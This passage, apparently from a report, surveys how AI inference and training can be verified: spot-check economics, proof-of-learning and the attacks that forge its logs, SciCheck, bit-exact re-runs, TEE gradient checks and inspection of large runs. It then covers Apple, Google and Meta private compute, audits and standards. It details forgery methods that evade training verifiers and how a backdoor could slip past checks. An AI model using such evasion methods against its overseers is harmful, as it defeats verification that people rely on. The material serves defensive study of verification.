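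An outsider can therefore expect to detect a different model or a serious fault, but not mild compression. Moonshot AI, which develops the open model Kimi K2, compared how other companies' versions of it called external tools, and found that some vendors' behaviour was only 61–72% similar to the reference. Such a figure is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether the vendor is running a cheaper model or a badly configured one.

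For a closed model, the only trusted source of replies to compare against is the owner's service. A customer can compare a reseller's replies with the owner's, as the researchers who exposed the "shadow APIs" did. If the owner quietly changes the model, the customer can at best compare new replies with old ones. This may reveal a change, but not which version the owner promised.

### Weights, a trusted machine and a penalty

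Apart from SVIP and some tests on text alone, all these checks require the model's weights. They therefore suit open models, as well as developers checking a cloud company that runs their closed model. A regulator or customer checking a closed model needs the owner's cooperation. Whoever repeats the run also has to see the prompt, so auditing real traffic conflicts with keeping it private. An auditor can send its own prompts instead, as long as the service can't tell them from a normal user's.

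The repeat run also has to be computed correctly. A checker whose chip is faulty, or who downloaded altered weights, will blame the wrong party. Running the check on the provider's hardware would make the comparison worthless unless something like a trusted execution environment (TEE) protects the check.

Finally, an occasional check deters cheating only if getting caught is expensive. Suppose a provider saves $s$ on each false answer, the checker examines a share $q$ of answers, and a provider that is caught pays $F$. Cheating loses money on average when

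$$qF > (1-q)\,s$$

If the checker examines one answer in 1,000, the penalty must be at least 999 times the saving from cheating to deter it. If cheating saves one cent per answer, the penalty must be about ten dollars, which is easy to arrange. But no realistic penalty is large enough to deter an attacker who stands to gain a million dollars from one false answer.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a working system built on such incentives. The project trained a model with help from computers whose owners it had no reason to trust, and used TOPLOC to check the text they generated. Checking was up to 100 times as fast as generating. The project could also check batches at random, paying for valid ones and penalising invalid ones. An anonymous participant can leave after being caught, so the penalty has to come out of a deposit or unpaid earnings. A commercial provider can lose its reputation,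 but only if the customer can prove the case to others. The provider therefore has to sign its replies or commitments, so that neither side can later change what it claims the model said.

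## Can a training run be verified?

A developer can log a training run so that an outsider can later repeat parts of it, but researchers have forged such logs using a small fraction of the computation that training takes. The alternatives are to repeat the whole run, produce a cryptographic proof that takes about a thousand times as long as the training, or rely on trusted hardware. Most published tests use models thousands of times smaller than today's largest.

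A training run is harder to check than a reply, which takes one pass through finished weights, because a tiny difference early in training carries over into many thousands of later steps. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, measured how far honest runs drift apart. They trained a small image model, ResNet-20, then repeated the training with the same starting weights, data order and settings. When they re-ran one step at a time, the resulting weights differed from the originals by about 0.1% of the distance between two independently trained models. When they re-ran the whole training, the difference was 95.5%, so an auditor who repeated the run would get what looks like an unrelated model. Software settings meant to make the calculations repeatable only reduced the difference to 57%.

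Large runs are harder to verify. The training data are often secret, but an auditor who repeats a step has to see its batch. Rounding also depends on the order in which thousands of GPUs combine their gradients. Faulty chips, like those that interrupted Llama 3's training, may also produce steps that nobody can reproduce, even if the developer keeps an honest log.

### Procedure and data are separate claims

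Peng and colleagues define verifiable training as showing that a model's weights come from the declared procedure, run on committed data with the agreed settings. This does not show that the data were sound, so a developer who trained as declared on a poisoned dataset would pass even a perfect check. Committing to the data stops the developer from showing an inspector a cleaner dataset later, but someone still has to examine the data, and an example that plants a backdoor may look harmless.

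### What proof-of-learning records

Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning to settle who owns a stolen model and to check work that a model's owner has given to other people's computers. The verifier re-runs only short stretches of training, to limit drift. The trainer saves the weights every $k$ steps and records which examples went into each batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the step size. The trainer then encrypts and signs this log, and can have it timestamped.

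The verifier first checks the starting weights. A new model starts from random numbers, so a statistical test can compare its starting weights with the declared distribution. The test is sensitive enough that ResNet-20 failed it after seven training steps on average. Without this check, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim the stolen weights were a lucky random start. A model that starts from another model's weights needs a proof for that earlier model too.

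Next, the verifier loads a saved checkpoint $W_t$, repeats the following $k$ steps with the logged batches and compares the result, $W'_{t+k}$, with the logged weights $W_{t+k}$. They match if

$$d(W_{t+k},\, W'_{t+k}) \le \delta$$

where $d$ is a distance, such as the square root of the sum of squared differences over all the weights. The tolerance $\delta$ has to be larger than the differences between honest re-runs, but well below the distance between two independently trained models.

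To save work, the verifier re-runs only the few largest updates in each epoch (one pass through the training data), because Jia and colleagues expected a forger's shortcuts to produce unusually large updates. ResNet-20's epochs had 390 steps, so re-running five stretches of ten steps repeats about 13% of the training, and the trainer has to save 39 checkpoints per epoch. Longer stretches need fewer checkpoints, but the verifier has to repeat more steps and tolerate more drift. Storage matters for large models because a checkpoint of a 70-billion-weight model takes about 700 gigabytes, at two bytes per weight and another eight for the optimiser's running averages.

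Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take at least as much computation as training, because working backwards from the finished weights requires a gradient calculation at every step. They supported this with analysis and tests of several strategies, but did not prove it for every strategy.

### Forging the log

The first published forgery came within months, in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021). The forger starts with a stolen model, invents the checkpoints leading up to it, and then alters the training examples slightly until training on them moves the model from one invented checkpoint to within the tolerance of the next.

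Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack was less powerful than it seemed. They couldn't get one version to work, and another worked only with loose settings. In one test, Zhang and colleagues had placed checkpoints 100 steps apart and set the tolerance at 10%. The attack failed when Fang and colleagues reduced these to 10 steps and 1%. The verifier chooses these settings, so it could easily have prevented the attack.

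Fang and colleagues also found a simpler forgery that doesn't depend on loose settings. The forger picks random starting weights and places closely spaced checkpoints along a straight line between these and the stolen weights. The forger also logs a tiny step size, so that the weights barely change when the verifier re-runs a stretch of training.

Suppose a model has a single weight, a forger logs it as rising from 0 to 1 in 1,000 equal jumps, and the tolerance is 0.008. When the verifier re-runs training from the checkpoint at 0.500, the weight ends at about 0.500, while the next logged value is 0.501. The difference of 0.001 is within the tolerance, so the stretch passes, although no training took place. In tests on two image models, this forgery passed even when the verifier re-ran every stretch, and the logged training data could be random. With checkpoints ten steps apart, the forger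 does at most about a thirtieth of the computation that honest training needs.

Another forgery exploits the rule of checking the largest updates. In each epoch, the forger performs five real training updates with a large step size and fills in the rest of the log with smaller, invented ones. A verifier who checks the five largest updates finds only real ones. The forgery worked every time, as long as the forger knew how many updates the verifier would check.

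### Repairs and open questions

Fang and colleagues proposed making the tolerance depend on how far the weights move. If $g$ is the logged movement over a stretch and $g'$ the movement in the re-run, the two match only if

$$\lVert g - g' \rVert < \alpha \min(\lVert g \rVert, \lVert g' \rVert)$$

In the example, $g'$ is almost zero, so the tolerance is almost zero too and the forgery fails. With $\alpha = 1$, this rule stopped every attack known at the time. But nobody knows how to choose the best tolerance, because the noise in honest training depends on the hardware and software.

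They also recommended committing to all the training data in advance, so that a forger can't invent suitable examples once the verifier has chosen what to check. A timestamp on the log prevents a thief who copies it from claiming to have had it first.

All the successful forgeries log steps that never took place. A more serious attack would find a real sequence of training steps that leads to the stolen weights and takes less computation than the original run. Fang and colleagues tried to build one and failed. Training a new model on any single example from the dataset never moved it closer to the stolen weights. This is encouraging, but it rules out only the strategies they tried. They concluded that nobody could currently prove a proof-of-learning scheme robust. Two years later, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed robustness and scaling as unsolved. The original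 protocol is therefore unsafe against a determined cheat, though newer designs reuse its idea of re-running parts of a log.

### SciCheck

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) combines re-running with commitments and a relative tolerance. The system is for scientists who want to verify a colleague's model. Before training, the colleague posts a blueprint to a ledger, a shared record that nobody can alter unnoticed. The blueprint fixes the dataset, architecture, settings and procedure. During training, the colleague commits to each epoch's checkpoints with a single hash.

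Random numbers that don't exist until after the commitment then select ten stretches of 50 steps for the verifier to re-run. If a stretch starts at weights $w$, the committed end is $w'$ and the re-run ends at $\hat{w}$, the error is

$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat{w} - w' \rVert}{\lVert \hat{w} - w \rVert}$$

A scientist who skips a stretch and commits the same weights as its start and end gets an error of exactly 1.

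The verifier also trains a reference model and compares its gradient statistics with those the scientist submits. One statistic measures how consistently the numbers in a gradient point the same way. If a cheat flips the signs of a share $s$ of these numbers, the statistic falls to about $(1-2s)^2$ of its honest value, so flipping 30% reduces it to about 16%. The statistics don't help against a scientist who stops training early and fills in the rest of the record with slightly altered copies of genuine statistics. These fabricated runs looked about as normal as honest ones on every statistical detector that Nguyen and colleagues tried.

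The test covered 1,620 runs of three kinds of network with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. The system rejected every run with flipped gradients or false labels. It also rejected 4.4% of honest runs for one kind of network and none for the other two. The only cheats it missed were fabricated runs. It accepted 31–47% of runs that were one-tenth fabricated and none that were half fabricated. Its F1 score, which combines missed cheats with false alarms, was between 0.906 and 0.976. A perfect score is 1, and rejecting every run would score 0.40.

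Re-running alone was as accurate as the full system on two of the networks and slightly more accurate on the third. It took under 1.5 seconds per submission, while the whole verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model, mainly because it included training a reference model. A verifier might do better to skip most of the reference training and re-run more stretches, although it would still need some training of its own to set the tolerance. Re-running 29 stretches instead of ten would catch at least 95% of runs in which a tenth of the training was fabricated.

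The tolerance is a weak point. GPU calculations for the image network weren't exactly repeatable, so the tolerance for $e$ rose as high as 0.84, and a stretch could be wrong by most of the distance it covered and still pass. If a dishonest trainer plants a backdoor in a single stretch, the verifier has only a 1.5–12% chance of sampling that stretch. The protocol also doesn't yet check that the stretches join up, so a dishonest trainer could commit to one run and submit the model from another.

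Nguyen and colleagues did not build the ledger or test forgers who design logs to survive re-running. The straight-line forgery should fail because the blueprint fixes the step size, but a forger might design another that passes. The verifier caught the runs with false labels because those labels differed from the ones in the blueprint's dataset. If that dataset had contained the false labels, the re-run would have matched.

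### Repeating a run exactly

If a check tolerates rounding differences, a forger can exploit that tolerance. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removes the need for it by making training repeatable to the last bit on different types of GPU. An auditor repeats the run and disputes the result if anything differs.

Each GPU calculates with more precision than the result needs and rounds after each intermediate calculation. If results are rounded to two decimal places and one GPU gets 0.123401 while another gets 0.123399, both round to 0.12. But 0.125001 and 0.124999 round to 0.13 and 0.12, because they lie on either side of the rounding boundary at 0.125. For values close to a boundary, the trainer records which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way. The auditor should follow such a record only where its own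 value is also close to the boundary, since otherwise the trainer could use false records to alter the result.

With this method, Srivastava and colleagues got identical results on three types of NVIDIA GPU, both for training from scratch and for fine-tuning. They tested ResNet-50, which has 23 million weights, and GPT-2, which has 117 million. If the trainer and the auditor disagree, they can use the halving search described earlier to find the first step where their results differ. For a run of a million steps, the search takes about 20 rounds, and the referee repeats only one step.

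The auditor, however, has to repeat the whole run. For the 70-billion-weight model discussed earlier, that means about $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, plus the added computation for the extra precision. Developers usually train large models with 16-bit numbers to save time, so they would notice the slowdown from the extra precision. A run on thousands of GPUs would also have to add their gradients in a fixed order.

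### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer could keep both the data and the weights secret, and the verifier wouldn't have to repeat any of the training. For each training step, the proof has to cover the gradient and the update as well as the model's predictions, and link the step's weights to the next step's. A single commitment to the weights isn't enough, because they change at every step. If each commitment took 39 minutes, as FlashProve's does, committing after each of 100,000 steps would take more than seven years.

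Chantasantitam and colleagues report that a proof of training takes 518 to 4,200 times as long as the training itself, citing *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* by Garg and colleagues (2023). That figure is for logistic regression, a simple classifier with a single layer of weights, so it shouldn't be quoted for neural networks.

For neural networks, Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported in 2024 that proving one training step took about 15 minutes for an image model with 10 million weights. Ge, Qu and colleagues write in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) that the overhead can exceed 1,000-fold for models of that size. With a 1,000-fold overhead, proving a 90-day run would take the same machines nearly 250 years.

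### Spot-checking a GPU from a protected CPU

Ge and colleagues use a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the CPU to check the work of an ordinary GPU. Older GPUs such as the A100 have no protected mode, and training entirely on the protected CPU took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long on their language-model tasks.

They aim to certify differential privacy, which limits how much any single person's record can influence a model. At each training step, the software shrinks any example's gradient that exceeds a set length, sums the gradients and adds random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company has a reason to promise it and then leave it out.

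In this design, the protected CPU holds the weights, generates the noise and performs each update. The GPU calculates the gradients, and the CPU repeats a random sample of those calculations to check them. This added 4.4–14.9% to the time of ordinary private training on a GPU. Without the checks, a company could secretly train a second model with no noise and send false gradients that slowly pull the certified model towards it.

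The CPU and the GPU round differently, so the check must tolerate small discrepancies. A cheat could exploit this tolerance by making many small alterations, as in the forgeries of proof-of-learning. Ge and colleagues therefore keep a running total of the discrepancies they find and limit the total for each run. This addresses a weakness of the original proof-of-learning check, which judged each stretch of training separately.

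The system is designed to catch frequent cheating and may miss rare cheating. In the attacks Ge and colleagues tried, false gradients in fewer than 50 steps, or at most 1% of a run, brought little or no gain in accuracy and no measurable loss of privacy. They don't claim this holds for every attack, and it may not hold for other goals, because someone who wants to plant a backdoor might need fewer steps than someone who wants a more accurate model. The certificate also depends on the CPU's protection, which an operator with an interposer may be able to break.

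### Inspecting a large run

Governments that agree to limit AI training would need a way to detect undeclared runs. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system with three parts. Firmware on specialised AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory, which an inspector could retrieve later. Developers would keep enough information about each run to prove how it produced those weights. Governments would monitor the supply of chips to stop anyone from secretly assembling a large number of them. Consumer devices would be exempt, and the design is meant to keep models and data confidential.

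An inspector could then match snapshots to declared runs, for instance by re-running training from the nearest checkpoint. A snapshot that matched no declared run would be evidence of a hidden one. Larger hidden runs are easier to detect by random sampling. If one occupied a tenth of the chips, 29 snapshots chosen at random would include at least one from it about 95% of the time.

Chip records would also limit how much computation a developer could hide. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips that each perform $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second. In 90 days they can perform about $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations. If the company declares a single run of $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, it has to explain how it used the other four-fifths of the capacity. The chips may have been idle or running models for users, so the gap is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the company broke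 a rule.

Shavit's design relies on a new variant of proof-of-learning, so its value depends on whether developers can forge their records. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses this problem. The developer commits in advance to the random seed that sets the data order, which leaves less freedom to fake a training history. The verifier also tests whether each checkpoint fits the data that supposedly came just before it. A model temporarily does better on examples it has just seen, so that improvement is missing if the developer names data it didn't use.

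Choi and colleagues reported that their checks caught all the attacks then known from the proof-of-learning literature. Their method provides evidence of which data a developer used, which chip records can't show. It detects large substitutions better than small additions, because a few undeclared examples among billions leave little trace in a checkpoint. Those few may still be enough to plant a backdoor.

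Experiments in 2026 tested two of the techniques such an inspection would need. SciCheck re-ran randomly chosen stretches of training from committed checkpoints, and Ge and colleagues checked a GPU's gradients during the run. SciCheck's largest network had about 500,000 weights, so its results are weak evidence of how reliably a run with billions of weights spread over thousands of chips could be checked, or what resources that would take.

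## What protection is in use, and what do security standards ask for?

Apple, Google and Meta each run some AI features on protected hardware that is meant to stop their own staff from reading users' requests. Protecting users' data is a separate aim from keeping the developer's weights secret or proving to an outsider which model produced a reply. Security standards deal mainly with the theft of weights. They usually recommend protecting data in use, but leave developers free to choose how.

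### Where the private services process requests

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 on servers with its own chips. In 2026 it began to extend the service to Google's data centres, using Intel's protected virtual machines, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. Where a compromised component could leak user data, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent makers. An attacker who stole one maker's signing key, as in the TEE.fail attack, should therefore still fail the other maker's check. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of every machine in the fleet. It said it would phase in the full protections during a preview in summer 2026.

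Meta's Private Processing handles WhatsApp features such as message summaries. It uses AMD's protected virtual machines with NVIDIA H100 GPUs, according to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026). In May 2026, Meta also announced Incognito Chat, which processes conversations with its chatbot inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), according to *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*.

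Meta acknowledges that the H100's memory and the links between GPUs are unencrypted. It relies partly on the speed of those links and on the lack of commercial equipment for tapping them. This is weak reassurance, since TEE.fail describes a homemade memory interposer that cost under $1,000.

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a system in which the servers that receive and route requests run in AMD's protected virtual machines, but the models run on Google's own TPU chips. Google says that its hardened TPU platform offers protection comparable to a typical trusted execution environment (TEE), and that nobody can log in to these machines and run commands. Schneier describes a TEE as separating the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it. Google does both for its TPUs, so the part of the service that runs the model lacks that separation.

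All three companies promise to discard requests after answering them. Meta has also turned off the persistent KV cache. This prevents the timing leak between users described earlier, but loses the efficiency gained by reusing the cache.

Some data still leaves Meta's protected machines. When the model runs a web search, it sends a query based on the conversation in plaintext through Meta's ordinary systems to a search company. Meta removes the user's identity, allows at most five queries of 100 characters per prompt, and lets users switch the feature off. But the queries can still reveal a medical problem or a name.

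### What outsiders can inspect

A hash in an attestation report is useful only if someone independent can examine the software it identifies. Apple publishes all the binaries, or compiled programs, that the service's servers run. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offers researchers a virtual copy of the environment and rewards for finding flaws. According to Google Cloud, Apple and Google have also open-sourced the software that runs beneath the service's virtual machines in Google's data centres.

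Meta records hashes of its software with Cloudflare, a network company, and a user's phone won't connect to a server whose software isn't in that log. Researchers whom Meta considers eligible can inspect the binaries but not the models or the system prompts (the standing instructions Meta gives a model), although the log contains hashes of both. The log is a simple list instead of a tree of hashes, so users have to trust Cloudflare to maintain it honestly. Meta may delay releasing software that contains an unannounced security fix, typically by up to 90 days.

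Google offered outsiders less when it launched its service in November 2025. It published hashes of its binaries and planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence later. Ten consultants from the security company NCC Group spent 100 working days reviewing the system, but they did not cover the AMD platform or the phone apps. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes the system in detail.

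A phone using Google's service encrypts its request with a public key, and a Google system called Keystore holds the matching private key. Keystore decrypts data only for servers that Borg Prime, another Google system, has approved after checking their attestation, so the phone relies on Google's check. Anderson and fellow consultants concluded that this gives strong protection against a rogue administrator, because no single insider should be able to misuse Borg Prime, Keystore or the TPU hardware. Google as a whole could still expose user data, for instance by having Borg Prime approve a server that copies every request. They considered this power unavoidable, because whoever builds the hardware can add a way to extract data.

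### Keeping requests away from a chosen machine

An attacker who controls one server may try to route a particular person's requests to it. To prevent this, all three companies try to choose the server without knowing who sent the request, a property they call non-targetability.

Google sends traffic through relays run by two network companies, Cloudflare and Fastly. A relay can see the user's internet address but can't decrypt the request. It forwards the request without the address to Google's server, which can decrypt it. The server also has to check that the request comes from a genuine device that hasn't exceeded its quota. The phone proves this with a token carrying a blind signature, which means that Google signed the token without seeing it.

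In a toy version, the signing server publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. The phone picks a token, 19, and a random number, 2. It computes $19 \times 2^3 = 152$, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 20. The server checks the phone's credentials, raises 20 to the power 7 and returns the remainder, 26. The phone divides by its random number to get 13, which is a valid signature because $13^3$ leaves a remainder of 19. In general,

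$$(t\,r^e)^d = t^d\,r \pmod N$$

where $t$ is the token, $r$ the random number, $N$ and $e$ the public numbers and $d$ the secret one. The signing server saw 20 and 26, so it can't recognise 19 and 13 when the phone later presents them. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

Apple's original 2024 design also combined blind signatures with an outside relay, and the phone encrypted each request for only a small group of servers. Meta uses a different kind of anonymous credential, with Fastly as the relay. Once Meta has picked a server, some features send data to it directly, which can reveal the user's IP address. In those cases, Meta relies on random choices among later connections, a minimum number of servers to choose from, and strict limits on retries.

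Anonymous routing doesn't protect everyone if some servers are compromised. An attacker who controls 1% of the servers receives about 1% of the requests. If someone sends 300 requests, there is a 95% chance that at least one reaches the attacker. The attacker can't choose whose requests to receive, but a request may contain its sender's name. Anderson and colleagues also found that an attacker might identify users of Google's service by matching the times of their requests. They rated this hard to exploit, and Google says its many simultaneous users hide the pattern.

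### What auditors found in Meta's service

Trail of Bits audited Meta's service before launch and found 28 problems, eight of them severe (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). The most instructive were in the software around the protected hardware.

Meta's virtual machines loaded some settings after the hardware had hashed the software. One such setting can make Linux load extra code when a program starts. A malicious employee could have used it to copy every message without changing the attestation report. The hash also didn't cover the tables that describe a machine's hardware to its operating system. A hostile hypervisor could have listed fake devices there, and the virtual machine would have given those devices access to its memory.

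Another problem was that the phone checked whether AMD's firmware was up to date by using the version number the firmware itself reported, which compromised old firmware could falsify. The phone now reads the number from a certificate signed by AMD.

The attestation reports also lacked a random number from the phone, so the phone had no way to check that they were new. An attacker who broke into one protected machine once could have saved its report and keys, then used them on a fake server indefinitely. Meta fixed this by including a fresh number from each connection in the report.

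Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems and partly fixed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, which Trail of Bits rated low severity or informational. The auditors expect other companies to make similar mistakes. They also noted that outsiders could not yet fully reproduce Meta's virtual machine images, which makes the published software harder to verify.

NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) is a separate review of Meta's service. Apple commissioned Ernst & Young to examine its controls over how it sets up these servers, covering the year to April 2026, according to Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026). Such an examination covers a company's procedures, while Trail of Bits looked for ways to break Meta's system.

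### Prompts, weights and proof of the model

The three consumer services are designed to protect prompts. Meta's list of assets to protect, for example, includes messages, keys and the trusted computing base, but not the weights. When a company runs its own model on its own machines, hiding the weights from the operator matters less, although it would still help prevent theft by employees.

Anthropic's research design, described earlier, protects both prompts and weights, and releases the key to the weights only after attestation. OpenAI proposed a similar arrangement in a 2024 post on secure infrastructure, with GPUs decrypting weights only after proving themselves genuine. Microsoft has offered cloud customers virtual machines with protected H100s since 2024, when it also previewed confidential inference for the speech-recognition model Whisper.

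*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes an August 2026 pilot in which Google used a TEE to let outside organisations, including Singapore's AI Safety Institute, test a Gemini Flash Lite model with confidential questions. The TEE hid the model's weights from the evaluators and their questions from Google, so Google couldn't train a model to do well on the questions. The test ran in Google's cloud, however, so the evaluators still relied on Google for the physical security of the machines.

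The table includes FlashProve, Anthropic's proof system, for comparison.

| System | User's or tester's data | Developer's weights | Proof of which model ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | protected | not a stated aim | attested software, no proof for each answer |
| Google Private AI Compute | protected from insiders | not a stated aim | Google's own check of attestation |
| Meta Private Processing | protected | not a stated aim | attested hash of a secret model |
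| Anthropic's confidential inference design | protected | protected | attested software, no proof for each answer |
| Google's double-blind pilot | protected | protected | attested environment, no proof for each answer |
| FlashProve (prototype) | visible to the prover | hidden from the verifier | mathematical proof |

Of the consumer services, Meta comes closest to identifying its model to outsiders, because its attestation evidence includes hashes of the models loaded on its machines. But attestation doesn't show that the loaded model wrote a particular reply.

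### What standards and laws ask for

The best-known scale for protecting weights has five security levels and comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Lahav and colleagues published in 2024 at RAND, a US research institute. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 criminal gangs and insiders, and level 5 the most capable states when they make a theft a top priority. The study recommends confidential computing among its priority measures. For level 5, it also proposes hardware that could run a model without giving out its weights, and physical limits on how much data can leave the machines that hold them.

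These levels measure resistance to theft, so a developer could reach a high one and still give users no way to check an answer. But protecting the weights from theft also helps prevent tampering, because an attacker who can't reach them usually can't change them.

NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies. Its 2024 guide to secure development of generative AI recommends protecting weights from unauthorised changes as well as unauthorised access. This recommendation covers the integrity of stored weights, but not whether a GPU multiplies them correctly. NIST's draft on hardware-enabled security, by Bartock and colleagues, describes techniques for protecting data in use.

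The European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but doesn't name a method. Developers can sign the 2025 code of practice to show that they comply. Its security chapter calls for encrypting unreleased weights in transit and at rest, and for using attested TEEs "as appropriate" when the weights are in use. A developer may substitute another measure that achieves the same objective.

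| Text | Status | Protection in use | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's security levels | recommendation | confidential computing recommended | outside the main aim |
| NIST's generative AI guide | voluntary | no specific method required | unauthorised changes to weights |
| EU code of practice, security chapter | voluntary, supports compliance with the AI Act | attested TEEs "as appropriate" | some measures against sabotage |
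| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | binding | adequate cybersecurity | only implied |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | binding once the rules apply | measures suited to the risk | resistance to attempts to alter outputs |

The rules for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, address integrity most directly. They require these systems to resist outsiders who try to change their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. This would cover an attacker who alters a model in memory, but not a provider who secretly substitutes a cheaper model. None of these texts requires a provider to prove to a user which model produced a reply.

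### Should private messages go into an enclave?

The sharpest dispute over these services is about messaging. With end-to-end encryption, only the participants' devices can decrypt a conversation. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, starts from users' assumption that what is at each end stays private to the participants. The secrecy of messages travelling between phones depends on mathematics. Once an app sends them to a TEE (often called an enclave), their secrecy also depends on chip makers, firmware and the security of the building that houses the hardware.

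Tech Policy Press' *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?* argues that AI features stretch the meaning of an "end" in end-to-end encryption. A user who pastes a conversation into a chatbot doesn't strictly break the encryption, though the other participants may feel betrayed. The article argues that an app that does this for the user should keep the processing on the user's device. It also reports that TEEs are insufficient for the strict confidentiality that end-to-end encryption promises. Meta partly addresses consent with a WhatsApp setting that lets users keep their messages out of AI features.

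The ACLU, a US civil liberties group, argues that a service like Meta's needs confidential data, unaltered code and attestation together. The audit supports this, because the settings flaw would have let an insider add code that copied the messages even though the attestation was valid and the memory was isolated.

Meta says its service is meant to preserve the same level of privacy as end-to-end encryption, but acknowledges that the different technology requires different security guarantees. It aims to "raise the bar" where end-to-end encryption is impossible and phones are too weak to run the model. Trail of Bits concludes that TEEs can support private AI features if developers get hundreds of details right. Anderson and colleagues point out that the cryptographic alternatives are far too slow for a modern model, and the times for encrypted inference support this.

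Much of the disagreement is about what protected processing should be compared with. It offers much more privacy than an ordinary chatbot, whose provider could read everything. But when people use it to summarize messages that would otherwise have stayed on the participants' phones, they accept a new risk.

Partial protection most clearly makes attacks harder for an employee or an intruder, who would have to defeat the attestation instead of just reading a database. It can also constrain Meta itself. If a government ordered Meta to add a backdoor, phones would reject the altered software unless it was in the log, where researchers might find the backdoor. However, an interposer installed in Meta's own data centre would not show up in the log.
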